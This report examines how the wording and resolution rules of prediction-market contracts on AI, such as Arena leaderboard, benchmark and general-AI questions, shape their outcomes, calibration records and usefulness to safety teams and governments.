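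Outsiders trying to identify a manipulator on Polymarket also need the blockchain record of completed trades, because the public feed of order-book changes is unreliable on who started a trade. Dubach compared the two and found that guesses from the feed about whether the buyer or the seller had started a trade were right only about 59% of the time, little better than chance. A claim that someone "bought up" an AI contract is therefore weak if it rests on the feed alone. The blockchain record shows which wallet bought, though not who owns it.

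## How the wording of AI questions decides the result

In the week of 16–22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's ranking with 1527 points, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 entered it in seventh place with 1503, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). That month, Fable 5.2 shared the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. A contract on the best AI model would have paid out on Google if its rules named Arena, but not if they named the index.

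### The clauses of a "best AI model" contract

Polymarket and Kalshi settle their monthly contracts using Arena, formerly called LMArena. Contrary Research explains how the site works. A user enters a prompt, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site ignores votes that come in after it has revealed the names. It then fits a score to each model, and on the usual scale a lead of d points means:

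Share of votes for the leader = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Gemini 4 Carbon's 24-point lead over Fable 5.2 corresponds to 53% of the votes. Claude Opus 4.6, an older model that Polymarket listed in April, had the same score as Fable 5.2. IT之家 cautions that the ranking reflects users' preferences and does not test ability. A new model needs a minimum number of votes before it appears in the ranking, so one released in the last days of a month may not appear in time to win.

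The remaining clauses vary between contracts that look alike. The table compares three Polymarket events, taken from Accrue's *Will Company D have the top AI model on August 31*, *Which company has top AI model end of December* and *Best AI model on April 17*, with a later one, Polymarket's *Best AI model on September 7*. The Kalshi rules come from Solflare's *Best AI in Feb 2026*, and the Manifold rules come from a copy of the question *What organization will top the LLM*.

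| Contract | Style control | Models ordered by | If models tie | Time of check (New York) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, August 2025 | Off | Score | Company name, alphabetically | Noon | Accrue |
| Polymarket, December 2025 | On | Score | Company name, alphabetically | Noon | Accrue |
| Manifold, end of 2025 | Not specified | Overall ranking | Joint winners | Midnight | *What organization will top the LLM* |
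| Kalshi, February 2026 | Off | Rank | Score, then votes, then earlier release | – | Solflare |
| Polymarket, 17 April 2026 | Off | Score | Model name, alphabetically | Noon | Accrue |
| Polymarket, 7 September 2026 | Off | Rank | Unrounded score, then model name | Noon | Polymarket |

**Style control** is a statistical adjustment for the length and formatting of answers, which can win votes regardless of content. Suppose voters choose model A over model B 52% of the time, but A writes longer answers, and the extra length alone would give A 55% of the votes if the answers were otherwise equally good. In log odds, A's lead is 0.08 and the effect of length is 0.20, so A's adjusted lead is −0.12, and A would get 47% of the votes if the answers were equally long. A therefore wins the contract with style control off, and B wins the one with it on. The first contract's price is a forecast of which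 answers people will like, formatting included, and the second's is closer to a forecast of which content they will like.

The versions of the question with style control on and off had the same winner on at least two dates, Google at the end of December 2025 and Anthropic at the end of February 2026. Accrue's *Which company has the #1 AI model end of February* gives the February result for the "on" version, and Accrue's page for the "off" version gives the other. The choice of leaderboard made more difference in November 2026 than style control did on either date.

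Contract titles don't reliably show which version of the Arena leaderboard decides the result. "Top AI model" meant style control off in August 2025 and on in December, and only a note in parentheses marked the change. Titles can also mislead about what Arena ranks. Accrue's *Which company has the #2 AI model end of February* records that Anthropic won the February contracts on both the best and second-best models, because Arena ranks models and one company can hold both places. Anyone who bought Google because it was likely to be the second-best company had misread the question.

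**Rank or score.** Kalshi's version uses "Rank (UB)", which is one plus the number of models whose margins of error lie entirely above the model's own. Several models can therefore share first place, and Kalshi breaks the tie by score. The model with the highest score is always among them, since no other model's margin of error can lie entirely above its own, so the winner is the same as if Kalshi used score alone. The choice between rank and score matters on Manifold, where the question pays joint winners. Google and OpenAI were sharing first place when the question's creator wrote the rules.

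The rule for breaking ties can decide which company wins a market on the best AI model. In the November ranking, the four models in seventh to tenth place had displayed scores between 1501 and 1503, so at least two were tied. If Anthropic and Google tied like this at the top, an alphabetical rule would resolve the market in Anthropic's favor. Two archives give different rules for the same Polymarket event in June 2026. Accrue's *Will Company F have the best AI model* breaks a tied score by alphabetical order, while Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of June* compares the exact scores first and uses alphabetical order only if those are equal too. If the site rounded both scores to 1510, a Google model with 1510.4 points would lose to an Anthropic model with 1509.6 under the first rule and win under the second.

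The Manifold question is about the leaderboard at midnight "on Dec 31st", which could mean the start or the end of that day. The check would therefore be either 12 hours before Polymarket's or 12 hours after.

Polymarket's April and September events treated unlisted models differently. The April event had spare contracts called "Model A", "Model B" and so on, and the first two had become Meta's Muse Spark and GLM-5.1 by the time it closed. The September event allowed no additions and counted every unlisted model, including any new Claude model, as "Other". Its prices were 62% for Claude Opus 5 at maximum effort, 10% for the same model at high effort, under 1% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 26% for Other. Because Other included new Claude models, the prices show only that the market's probability of Anthropic leading was between about 73% and 99%. Other would also have won if the leaderboard had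 permanently closed, whereas the April rules called for using a different source.

Kalshi's contracts on the LiveBench coding ranking have no outcome for unlisted companies. 商傳媒 reports that all nine contracts pay nothing if a company without a contract leads at 10 a.m. New York time on 31 December. Abacus.AI, which has no contract, was fifth in August with 82.47 points, against the leader's 85.99. The expert panel gave unlisted companies a 9.5% chance, and if that was right, fair prices for the nine contracts would have added up to 90.5 cents. Readers often rescale prices to total 100%, which here would have raised every company's chance by about a tenth of its value.

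Contracts on model releases have similar clauses. Polymarket Explorer's *Will GPT-5 be released on August 6* counts any product named GPT-5, or one that people recognize as a successor to GPT-4 in the way GPT-4 succeeded GPT-3. A product named GPT-4.5 does not count. The price therefore depended partly on what traders expected OpenAI to name the model.

### Benchmarks that change under a question

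Fixed rules don't help much if the test itself changes. Epoch AI's review describes several cases of this in the 2025 AI Digest survey.

The answer to a question about the "highest reported score" depends partly on which tests people run. RE-Bench averages scores over seven research tasks, but the result of 1.13, close to the median forecast of 1.1, came from testing Gemini 3 Pro on only five of them. If the model had averaged below about 1.03 on the other two, the full score would have been below the forecast; an average of 0.6 would have brought it down to 0.98. Epoch AI also thinks it plausible that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 would have scored higher if tested.

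The starting figure for FrontierMath came from OpenAI, which had measured o3 at about 24%, but Epoch AI's tests decided the result, and they put o3 at 18.7% at best. Forecasters who added a year's expected progress to 24% therefore started about five points too high. The later respondents overshot by roughly ten points, and the different starting figure could account for about half of that.

The question on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks was worded so that either of two conditions was enough for a Yes. OpenAI's rating would rise to "high" if a model helped an expert to develop a new kind of threat *or* gave someone with basic training enough help to create a known one. Many respondents argued that the first was unlikely, and they seem to have been right, but GPT-5.2 appears to have met the second. The median forecast of 30% was too low partly because respondents had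 concentrated on the condition that was harder to meet.

The revenue question was about the yearly rate at the end of 2025, not the total for the year. Of the 33 respondents who explained their forecasts, nine clearly meant the yearly rate, two meant the total, and the other 22 could have meant either. Epoch AI doubts that this confusion explains much of the error, since the survey gave the starting values as yearly rates.

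The computer-use test OSWorld had the messiest outcome. Epoch AI first gave the top score as 66.3% and later revised it to 72.6%. No money depended on the figure, and the median forecast of 60% was too low either way. But suppose that a contract had paid out if the score reached 70% by the end of 2025. There would have been a reasonable case for each of three results:

- No, because the first published figure was 66.3%.
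- Yes, because the corrected figure was 72.6%.
- Annulment, because a major update in July had changed most of the tasks, so the benchmark at the end of the year was not the one that traders had bet on.

The two scores differ by about 23 of OSWorld's 361 tasks, which is fewer than the roughly 36 tasks that depend on live web data. That data can change from one test to the next, so the scores are less distinct than they look.

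### Who decides

How such a contract would resolve depends on the site. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* explains that a Kalshi staff member decides whether events meet the criteria, and gives an example close to the OSWorld case. A Kalshi contract on the number of people who watched the 2025 Oscars was to resolve when a major news source published a figure. *The New York Times* published one within minutes and a higher one the next day, and Kalshi used the first figure. By the same logic, the OSWorld contract would have resolved No. The rules for Kalshi's LiveBench contracts avoid this ambiguity by excluding any revision after the deadline.

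Polymarket leaves the decision to UMA, a system in which owners of a cryptocurrency vote on disputed results. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) describes the steps:

1. Someone proposes a result and puts up a deposit.
2. Others have between two hours and two days to challenge it. If nobody does, it becomes final.
3. If someone challenges it, token holders vote in secret and then reveal their votes, which takes two to four days. Those who voted for the losing side forfeit some of their tokens.

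The penalty encourages voters to choose the answer they expect others to choose. That is usually the true answer, because it is the easiest to coordinate on. But *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) notes that large holders have enough votes to influence results. It also describes a chess championship that named two winners when the market's rules allowed only one outcome to resolve Yes. Without the alphabetical clause, a tie between two AI companies would create the same problem.

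Astral Codex Ten reports one known clear breakdown, in a contract on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States. Voters had already decided that an apparent agreement in February 2025 did not count. In March, holders of Yes shares pressed for a new vote while Polymarket's staff were away. An employee recommended No two minutes before voting closed, saw that it was too late to change the outcome, and switched to Yes, which won 99% of the vote.

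Most disputes are good-faith disagreements about what a word means. Steptoe's *It's Not on the House* describes one over whether Cardi B "performed" at the Super Bowl by dancing and mouthing lyrics, which affected contracts on both Kalshi and Polymarket. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports that a contract on whether Ukraine's president had worn a suit first resolved Yes and then, after nine days and several disputes, No. More than 57% of its $242 million in volume came in the last six days, when traders already knew what he had worn and were forecasting the vote on how the contract would resolve.

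Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) put the trading volume in all disputed Polymarket events at $972 million. That doesn't mean that voters got $972 million worth of contracts wrong, and Astral Codex Ten points out that Polymarket resolves about a thousand markets a month and Kalshi about five thousand. For most prices the risk is negligible, but it matters for cheap contracts. If an event has a 2% chance and the site resolves 1% of such questions the wrong way, then:

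Chance of a Yes resolution = 0.02 × 0.99 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.03

A price of 3 cents would be correct for a trader even though the event has only a 2% chance of happening. Some of the apparent favorite–longshot bias could come from traders who allow for mistakes of this kind.

Manifold's moderators would probably let whoever wrote the OSWorld question choose any of the three results, since none is plainly wrong. Metaculus's administrators could annul the question. Because no money is at stake, whoever decides is under less pressure, but forecasters still have to guess how that person will read the rules.

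### Five meanings of general AI

Wording matters most when the event has no accepted definition.

| Question | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weak" general AI | One system passes a short list of tests, including learning an old Atari game |
| Metaculus, general AI | One system passes a harder list, including a long conversation test and assembling a model car |
| Manifold, a popular version | An AI passes a demanding Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human |
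| Polymarket and Kalshi | OpenAI announces that it has achieved general AI |
| AI Digest survey | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |

The two Metaculus questions give a rough measure of how much wording can change a forecast. In March 2023 the site's forecasters expected weak general AI in a little over two years and general AI in ten. Changing the list of tests therefore moved the date by almost eight years, on the same site and in the same month. Two reports of "when forecasters expect AGI" could have differed by that much, depending on which question they cited.

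One person can consistently give very different probabilities for these questions. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 60% chance that one system will pass the harder Metaculus tests by 2033. If that happens, she gives a 50% chance that machines will also do every job better and more cheaply by then, and no chance otherwise, so her answer to the survey's question is 30%. Two sites that each asked one of these questions could show 60% and 30% even if all their users agreed with her.

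Some gaps between forecasts have causes other than wording. Half of the survey's respondents expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030, while the median Metaculus forecast for general AI, made a year after the survey, was about 2033. The survey's definition is much stricter, so its date should have been later if the same people had answered both questions, but it was about three years earlier. The difference must come from who answered or from what they learned in the year between, and correcting for the definitions would make it larger.

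OpenAI could make its announcement before a system passes any of the tests or long after, so that event is neither stricter nor looser than the others. The announcement's market price depends on the company's incentives as well as its technology, and on an exchange it also includes the cost of waiting for a distant payout. These effects are hard to separate when comparing that price with a Metaculus date.

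### How resolution changes the calibration record

**Annulled questions.** The survey's respondents put a 40% chance on a rise in OpenAI's rating for persuasion, but the company removed that category in April 2025 and the question was annulled. Their forecasts on the other three ratings, all of which rose, have a Brier score of 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 that a constant 50% would get. With persuasion included, the score would have been 0.283 if that rating had risen and 0.233 if it had not. With so few questions, the outcome of this one would have determined whether the forecasters did better or worse than a constant 50%.

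Annulling questions could also remove a disproportionate number of cases where progress was fast from the record, because companies drop risk categories and researchers retire benchmarks when the technology has outgrown them.

**Early Yes outcomes.** Questions of the form "Will this happen by the deadline?" can resolve Yes on any day, but they usually have to wait until the deadline to resolve No. Suppose that sites open 100 such questions in January 2025 and another 100 in January 2026. Each has a deadline two years after it opens, and each starts at 40%. That price is exactly right, and the events that do happen are spread evenly over the two years. An analyst collects every resolved question at the end of 2026:

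1. The first group is complete, with 40 Yes and 60 No.
2. The second group is halfway through. Twenty of its questions have resolved Yes and none has resolved No.
3. The sample has 60 Yes and 60 No, so 50% of the questions priced at 40% came true.

The forecasters seem to have forecast ten points too low, although they made no error. If the second group had 300 questions because interest in AI had grown, the share of resolved questions that resolved Yes would be 100 out of 160, or 63%. The same effect made Metaculus's early AI date questions look like underestimates in 2021, until Dillon counted the questions that were still open. The problem can be fixed by including only questions whose original deadline has passed, whether or not they resolved early. In this example, that leaves the first group, where 40% resolved Yes.

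A Polymarket contract resolves some time after its event, depending on when someone proposes an outcome and whether anyone disputes it. A price taken three days before resolution may therefore already reflect the news. For the suit contract, even a price from a week before the final resolution would have come after the event. *Whether Is Not When* (2026), a study of Polymarket trades up to September 2026, avoids this problem by dating each event by the first web report that meets the contract's rules.

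Polymarket's three February 2026 events on the best, "#1" and "#2" AI models had 74 contracts between them, all of which depended on the state of one leaderboard on one day. Anthropic won all three events, and the other 71 contracts paid nothing. An analyst who treats the 74 contracts as independent will report a margin of error up to 8.6 times too small (the square root of 74). Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of October* lists another 23 contracts with a single winner, Google.

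Contracts with different deadlines for the same event cause the same problem. If a company releases a model in May, the contracts for June, September and December all resolve Yes. *Whether Is Not When* groups such contracts into "deadline ladders" for analysis.

Untraded placeholders at 50% can distort the results more than the links do. The April event had 12 of them among its 25 contracts, and they add 0.12 to its average Brier score, which is about the whole score for many datasets in this field.

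### Whether precise questions are worth answering

One objection to such careful wording is that it makes questions easier to score but less useful. The September contract supports this objection, because most of the difference between 62% and 10% concerned two effort settings of the same Claude model, which hardly anyone needs to forecast. An official who wants to know whether AI will disrupt the labor market learns little from a ranking that depends on unrounded vote scores at noon.

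Looser wording would not have helped the official much. The suit contract was about something everyone could see in photographs, yet its traders still ended up betting on how strangers would vote. A contract on whether AI had "transformed the economy" would be far worse. Someone would eventually have to make the definition precise, and it is better for forecasters to see the precise version before they answer.

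A precise contract can still inform a broader question if the reader estimates the connection between them separately. Suppose a contract gives Google a 70% chance of leading Arena, and a company wants to know whether Google's model will suit its office work best. Its staff think the chance is 40% if Google leads and 20% if it does not:

0.70 × 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.34

The answer falls only to 32% if the market is wrong and the true figure is 60%, but it rises to 48% if the staff are wrong and the 40% should be 60%. In cases like this, the main weakness is the connection between the leaderboard and the work, which a better-calibrated price would do little to fix.

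A question can be both precise and relevant. Accountants can check the combined revenue of three AI companies, and that figure is a better indicator of AI's economic importance than a leaderboard is. Question writers could use more measures like this, but they would have to state whether they mean the yearly rate or the year's total.

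## What these forecasts add to capability forecasting and planning

People who plan for AI progress can also extend measured trends, consult expert panels, hire professional forecasters or run AI forecasting systems. Studies have compared some of these sources with crowds or with each other, but mostly on elections, economics and other general questions.

### Trends and expert panels

Anyone can extrapolate a trend for free, but the result depends on which period they extrapolate from. Sarma and colleagues cite a finding that the length of task AI can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median forecast for the end of 2026 that implied the same rate, so a planner could have reproduced it with simple arithmetic. It was harder to judge whether the faster growth of recent months would last.

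The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) shows how widely experts differ. In 2025 it asked experts for the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous mathematical problems, by 2040. A quarter of them said at least 81%, and another quarter said 30% or less. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year. In November, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is on the list.

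If the yearly chance were constant, an 81% chance by 2040 would imply about a 15% chance by the end of 2026, and a 30% chance would imply about 3.5%. So the early proof favors the optimistic quarter by roughly four to one, but it is a single event. The survey forecasts of benchmark scores for 2025 erred in both directions, so Alexander goes too far in saying that forecasters have underestimated AI every year. He calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because of this underestimation, but notes that some experts see no problem.

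Direct comparisons of crowd and expert forecasts on AI questions are few and small. Steinhardt ranked Metaculus above a panel of AI experts based on only two benchmarks. Kalshi's traders and another expert panel disagree on the LiveBench question that resolves on 31 December, but a single result will provide little evidence about which source is better.

### Professional forecasters and bots

Alexander estimates that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. An AI forecaster will answer almost any question immediately. Metaculus regularly compares a team of its best bots with a team of ten professionals. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' scores, which are negative when the professionals did better.

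A score of −20 means the bots' log score was on average 0.20 lower than the professionals'. On a Yes/No question where the professionals gave the actual outcome a 70% chance, the typical bot forecast would then be 70% × e^−0.20, or 57%. The last column shows this conversion for each season.

| Season | Bots' score | Bots' forecast where professionals gave 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 63% |
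| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 64% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 59% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | 57% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 70% |

The summer result is a near tie (p = 0.935), but that p-value implies a margin of error of about six points, so either team could be ahead by that much. Individual professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten. The choice of bots also matters, because a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

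In September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest between people and machines, for the first time (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026). The best AI had come third in the spring. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) shows a bot leading the best human by 661 points to 621 in August, with bots in five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. Both contests cover many subjects, so neither measures accuracy on AI questions alone.

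The comparison with superforecasters is more disputed. In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best AI systems had probably caught up on its benchmark. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts all date from July 2024, when superforecasters worked mostly alone and hardly updated their answers. Good Judgment sells superforecasts, but the objection is fair because a planner would hire a team that discusses the question and follows the news.

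Someone who already has a market price mainly needs to know whether an AI forecast adds information to it. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) tested this on 322 actively traded markets about politics, economics, AI and technology, with forecasts at five dates for each. The market had a better Brier score (0.1106) than the AI system (0.1258), but a combination of the two beat either one.

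A less accurate forecast can improve a better one if their errors differ. For a simple average of two forecasts:

Brier score of the average = average of the two Brier scores − (average squared difference between the forecasts) / 4

The market's score is 0.1106, and the mean of its score and the AI forecast's score is 0.1182. Averaging the two forecasts therefore beats the market alone if their squared differences average more than 0.0304, which is a typical disagreement of about 17 percentage points. The disagreement needed is smaller if the AI forecast gets less than half the weight.

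The AI system in that test could search the news, which makes a large difference. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) gave models only the text of Polymarket questions. On about 1,500 recent questions, four older Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, compared with 0.216 for always forecasting the base rate. Their scores on about 95 science and technology questions were similar (0.159 to 0.190). Asking a chatbot for a probability without letting it look anything up is therefore a poor substitute for a well-traded market, although the study did not compare the models with market prices.

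### Which markets serve decisions

Asterisk's analysis began with about 194,000 Kalshi and Polymarket markets, mostly from January 2024 to March 2026. The author removed subjects such as sports, crypto and entertainment, then used AI tools to sort the remaining 13,500. Only 6,797 of these, or 3.5% of the original markets, could plausibly help anyone make a decision.

| Possible use | Markets | Trading volume | Author's judgment |
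|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring risks | 2,821 | $3.8 billion | Useful, mainly through news reports |
| Forecasting policy | 1,710 | $1.42 billion | Accurate but little used; tariff markets are the most valuable |
| Interpreting news | 1,647 | $1.25 billion | Mostly repeats other economic forecasts, but faster |
| Checking leaders' claims | 184 | $173 million | Unlikely to change decisions |
| Finding new information about AI | Dozens | $25 million | Too low in quality for decisions |

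The AI figure looks too low. Polymarket's December 2025 event on the best AI model alone had $36.3 million in volume, so the filters or the sorting must have missed many AI contracts. One person also made the judgments of usefulness, and the author runs a company that sells AI forecasts. But the criticism of the AI markets is about their questions, so it does not depend on the count.

The author finds evidence that markets help people monitor known risks, but no evidence that they detect new ones. A story usually has to be prominent before it attracts enough traders to produce a useful price, and journalists cite prices about conflicts they are already covering. In December 2021, Kalshi traders gave a 3% chance that German COVID cases would exceed 35,000 in a certain week. The Omicron variant arrived a week later, and the contract resolved Yes. As a counterexample, the author learned about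 COVID from Metaculus in February 2020, in time to cancel a trip.

A safety team can use markets the same way to follow an expected model release or a pending law, but it should not expect a warning about a capability that no question covers. Minerva's jump on the MATH benchmark surprised forecasters even though a question existed.

### An 8-cent contract and a six-month decision

Suppose a safety team is considering whether to prepare for AI that can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack unaided. A contract on this capability appearing within six months costs 8 cents. Preparing would cost $300,000 and would prevent $3 million of damage if the capability appeared. On average, preparing is worthwhile if

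probability × $3 million > $300,000

which requires a probability above 10%.

| True probability | Expected damage prevented | Net gain from preparing |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | $120,000 | −$180,000 |
| 8% | $240,000 | −$60,000 |
| 15% | $450,000 | +$150,000 |

A team that trusts the market price will not prepare, which is the right choice if the true probability is 4% but the wrong one if it is 15%. If preparing cost only $150,000, the threshold would be 5% and the team would prepare at the market price. That would be a mistake if the true probability were 4%. The team should prepare at all three probabilities if the cost is $60,000, and at none of them if it is $600,000.

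The favorite–longshot bias could make the price of 8 cents too high, while forecasters' record on benchmarks suggests that it could be too low. If the team thinks the true probability is either 4% or 15%, and 8% on average, it must give 15% a 36% chance of being correct. Finding out which figure is correct would then be worth about $55,000, because there is a 36% chance that the team would prepare after all and gain $150,000. It would be worth spending part of that amount on testing current models on parts of the attack.

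Preparation time can matter as much as the price. If preparing takes three months and the capability is equally likely to appear at any point in the six months, the team has only a 50% chance of being ready when it appears. This halves the damage the team can expect to prevent and raises the threshold to 20%, so even a 15% chance would not justify this plan. A cheaper or faster plan might still be worthwhile.

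Before using the 8-cent price, the team can make five checks:

- Wording: would the contract pay if a company only announced the capability, or fail to pay if the company kept it secret? If so, the team needs its own estimate of how often the contract and the real event would differ.
- Depth: how much money would move the price to 4 or 15 cents? If a few hundred dollars would do it, the price may reflect one person's opinion.
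- Horizon: with savings accounts paying 4%, the price could stay at 8 cents even if every trader believed the chance was 6.2%. Waiting can therefore explain an error of about two points here, but much more on a contract that runs for years.
- Related contracts: a version with a later deadline should normally cost at least as much. If the later one is cheaper and the rules are otherwise the same, at least one price is probably out of date.
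- Past error: how did prices on the same site, for the same kind of question and at the same distance from the deadline, compare with the outcomes? Only questions whose original deadlines have passed should count.

### Correcting a price without an AI slope

Readers could use the recalibration slopes for other subjects to correct AI prices. Leaving a price uncorrected also assumes a slope, of exactly 1. Most of Le's slopes for distant contracts are above 1, so if AI resembles the other subjects, a slope somewhat above 1 is a better guess. Kalshi's average slope of 1.32 would turn a price of 8 cents into a probability of about 4%.

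The argument against correcting AI market prices with slopes from sports or politics is that the slopes vary too much. For an 8-cent contract, they give probabilities from 1.4% to 8.7%. None comes close to 15%, which would take a slope of about 0.71. Such a correction therefore cannot account for the underestimates that forecasters have often made on AI benchmarks.

The same kind of formula works well when people fit it to the source they want to correct. Alur and colleagues found that language models hedge, for example by forecasting 60% when 85% would be right. Their system corrects for this by moving forecasts away from 50%. Nobody has measured the equivalent bias for AI contracts.

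A sensible compromise is to use the formula to test a decision rather than to replace the price. If the team's threshold is 10%, every slope from the other subjects leads to the same decision as the raw price, which is not to prepare. The team can then concentrate on whether 8% is too low. If the threshold is 5%, the decision depends on the slope, so the team needs better evidence before it spends the money.

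### A government reads a ten-year forecast

Sarma and colleagues compare several methods of forecasting when general AI will arrive. In surveys of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. A 2020 model based on computing power put general AI around 2050, and versions with newer data give about 2030. The date forecast on Metaculus has also moved much earlier.

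The agreement on direction strengthens the signal somewhat, as Sarma and colleagues think, but the people behind each forecast follow the same news, so the three findings are not independent. The dates are much less reliable. When the 2023 survey asked about the full automation of labor instead, the median was 2116, 69 years later. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, a 2023 essay, also argues that even excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions.

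The government can still act if its choice is the same under very different forecasts. Suppose a policy takes three years to put in place, and the government can start now or wait two years. The table gives the chance that general AI arrives before the policy is ready, assuming a constant yearly chance.

| Ten-year forecast | Too late if it starts now | Too late if it waits | Added by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
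| 25% | 8.3% | 13.4% | 5.1 points |
| 50% | 18.8% | 29.3% | 10.5 points |
| 75% | 34.0% | 50.0% | 16.0 points |

If being late would cost $10 billion, waiting adds an expected cost of $510 million under the lowest of these forecasts and $1.6 billion under the highest. The government might be considering two policies:

1. An institute that tests AI for dangerous capabilities would cost $100 million a year. Waiting saves $200 million, which is less than the added risk under all three forecasts, so the government should start now.
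2. A national retraining program would cost $1 billion a year. Waiting saves $2 billion, which is more than the added risk under all three forecasts, so the government should wait.

Neither choice requires knowing whether the ten-year probability is 25% or 75%. Waiting on the institute would make sense only if the probability were below about 10%. The invented costs now matter more than the forecast, and officials can investigate many of them without predicting AI progress.

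Planners who wait should also watch for specific developments. Sarma and colleagues recommend setting triggers in advance, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks, or automating more than half of AI research. They separate three stages: a capability exists, people use it widely, and it changes the economy. Safety measures have to start at the first stage, because a dangerous capability can cause harm before most people have access to it, but retraining workers can wait until the labor market changes. In American manufacturing, the productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after factories began to adopt it, though AI may spread much faster.

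The same review acknowledges that if general AI arrives in the late 2020s, a government that relies on triggers and waits for clear evidence may have no time to respond. That is a reason to complete slow and inexpensive steps early, such as hiring technical staff or drafting emergency powers.

### Conditional questions and causes

A government cannot learn from a 50% forecast whether its own actions would change the outcome. Sarma and colleagues think this is one reason officials have underused forecasts, and they recommend conditional questions, such as how likely Y is if the government does X. On an exchange, traders get their money back if the condition is not met. If a law has a 10% chance of passing, a bet conditional on its passage has a 90% chance of being refunded, so traders have little reason to research it.

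Even accurate conditional forecasts do not by themselves show what a policy would cause. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and a legislature is considering a law requiring safety tests.

| Progress | Chance that the law passes | Chance of a serious accident with the law | Chance without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 80% | 30% | 40% |
| Slow | 20% | 5% | 10% |

The law reduces the chance of an accident in both cases. But it usually passes when progress is fast, so the conditional forecasts are:

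If the law passes: 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 5% = 25%

If it does not: 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10% = 16%

For the same mix of fast and slow progress, the law lowers the chance of an accident by 7.5 points, from 25% if it never passes to 17.5% if it always does. Comparing the 25% chance when the law passes with the 16% chance when it doesn't would wrongly suggest that the law causes accidents, because the mix of fast and slow progress differs between those two cases.

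The calculation works because the table includes the only factor that affects both the law and accidents. In reality, many factors may affect both, such as a recent scandal or a change of government. Alexander suggests that AI forecasters could consider far more combinations of factors than people can. Ten factors with two possible values each produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human panel but might cost little to run on a computer. At least one company does something similar, but no study has tested how well it works. Even with many factors, the analysis could still omit an important one.

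AI systems may also be worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The Forecasting Research Institute found this in a test about a year before Alexander's November 2026 post, and the experts interviewed for the post still expected the best superforecasters to do better. To study causes directly, the institute is using the strategy game *Freeciv*, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows. They can't do this with an AI law. A forecaster that fails in the game would be hard to trust on real policies, though success in the game might not carry over to them.

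### What institutions have done with forecasts

Google, Microsoft, the CIA and British intelligence analysts have tried internal prediction markets. An Asterisk article describes the trials as small, with some more successful than others, but names no decision that they changed. The article's author built Google's current market in 2020 and included entertaining questions to attract users, as the creators of its 2005 predecessor had done.

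Public forecasts have had little visible effect on institutions either. The same author says that Metaculus has produced thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over more than a decade "with minimal institutional impact". The site has also tried conditional questions, but potential users have not adopted them. Kalshi offered weekly markets on COVID cases and vaccinations, but no hospital system or public health agency seems to have used the prices. Those markets averaged only $8,000 in volume and had several large misses, so ignoring them may have been reasonable.

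Funders have shown more interest in AI forecasts, as Open Philanthropy's tournament and Ryan Kidd's use of Manifold and Metaculus illustrate. Neither example shows that a forecast changed where money went. Alexander expects AI safety funders to be easier to persuade than politicians, and thinks good automated forecasts of AI progress could quickly influence the funders' grants.

There is some evidence that forecasts would affect policy if officials took them seriously. Sarma and colleagues describe exercises in 2024 in which participants recommended responses to scenarios about general AI. The recommendations varied greatly depending on how participants defined general AI and how much time they thought they had. These were simulations, but they suggest that a misleading forecast date or a poorly worded question could do real damage.

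The leading laboratories base their safety policies on what models can do rather than when they will be able to do it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a framework that requires stronger protections when a model reaches certain dangerous capabilities. A laboratory can test its own model for these capabilities without a market price, but it might use one to decide how early to start building the protections, since some could take longer to build than the next model.
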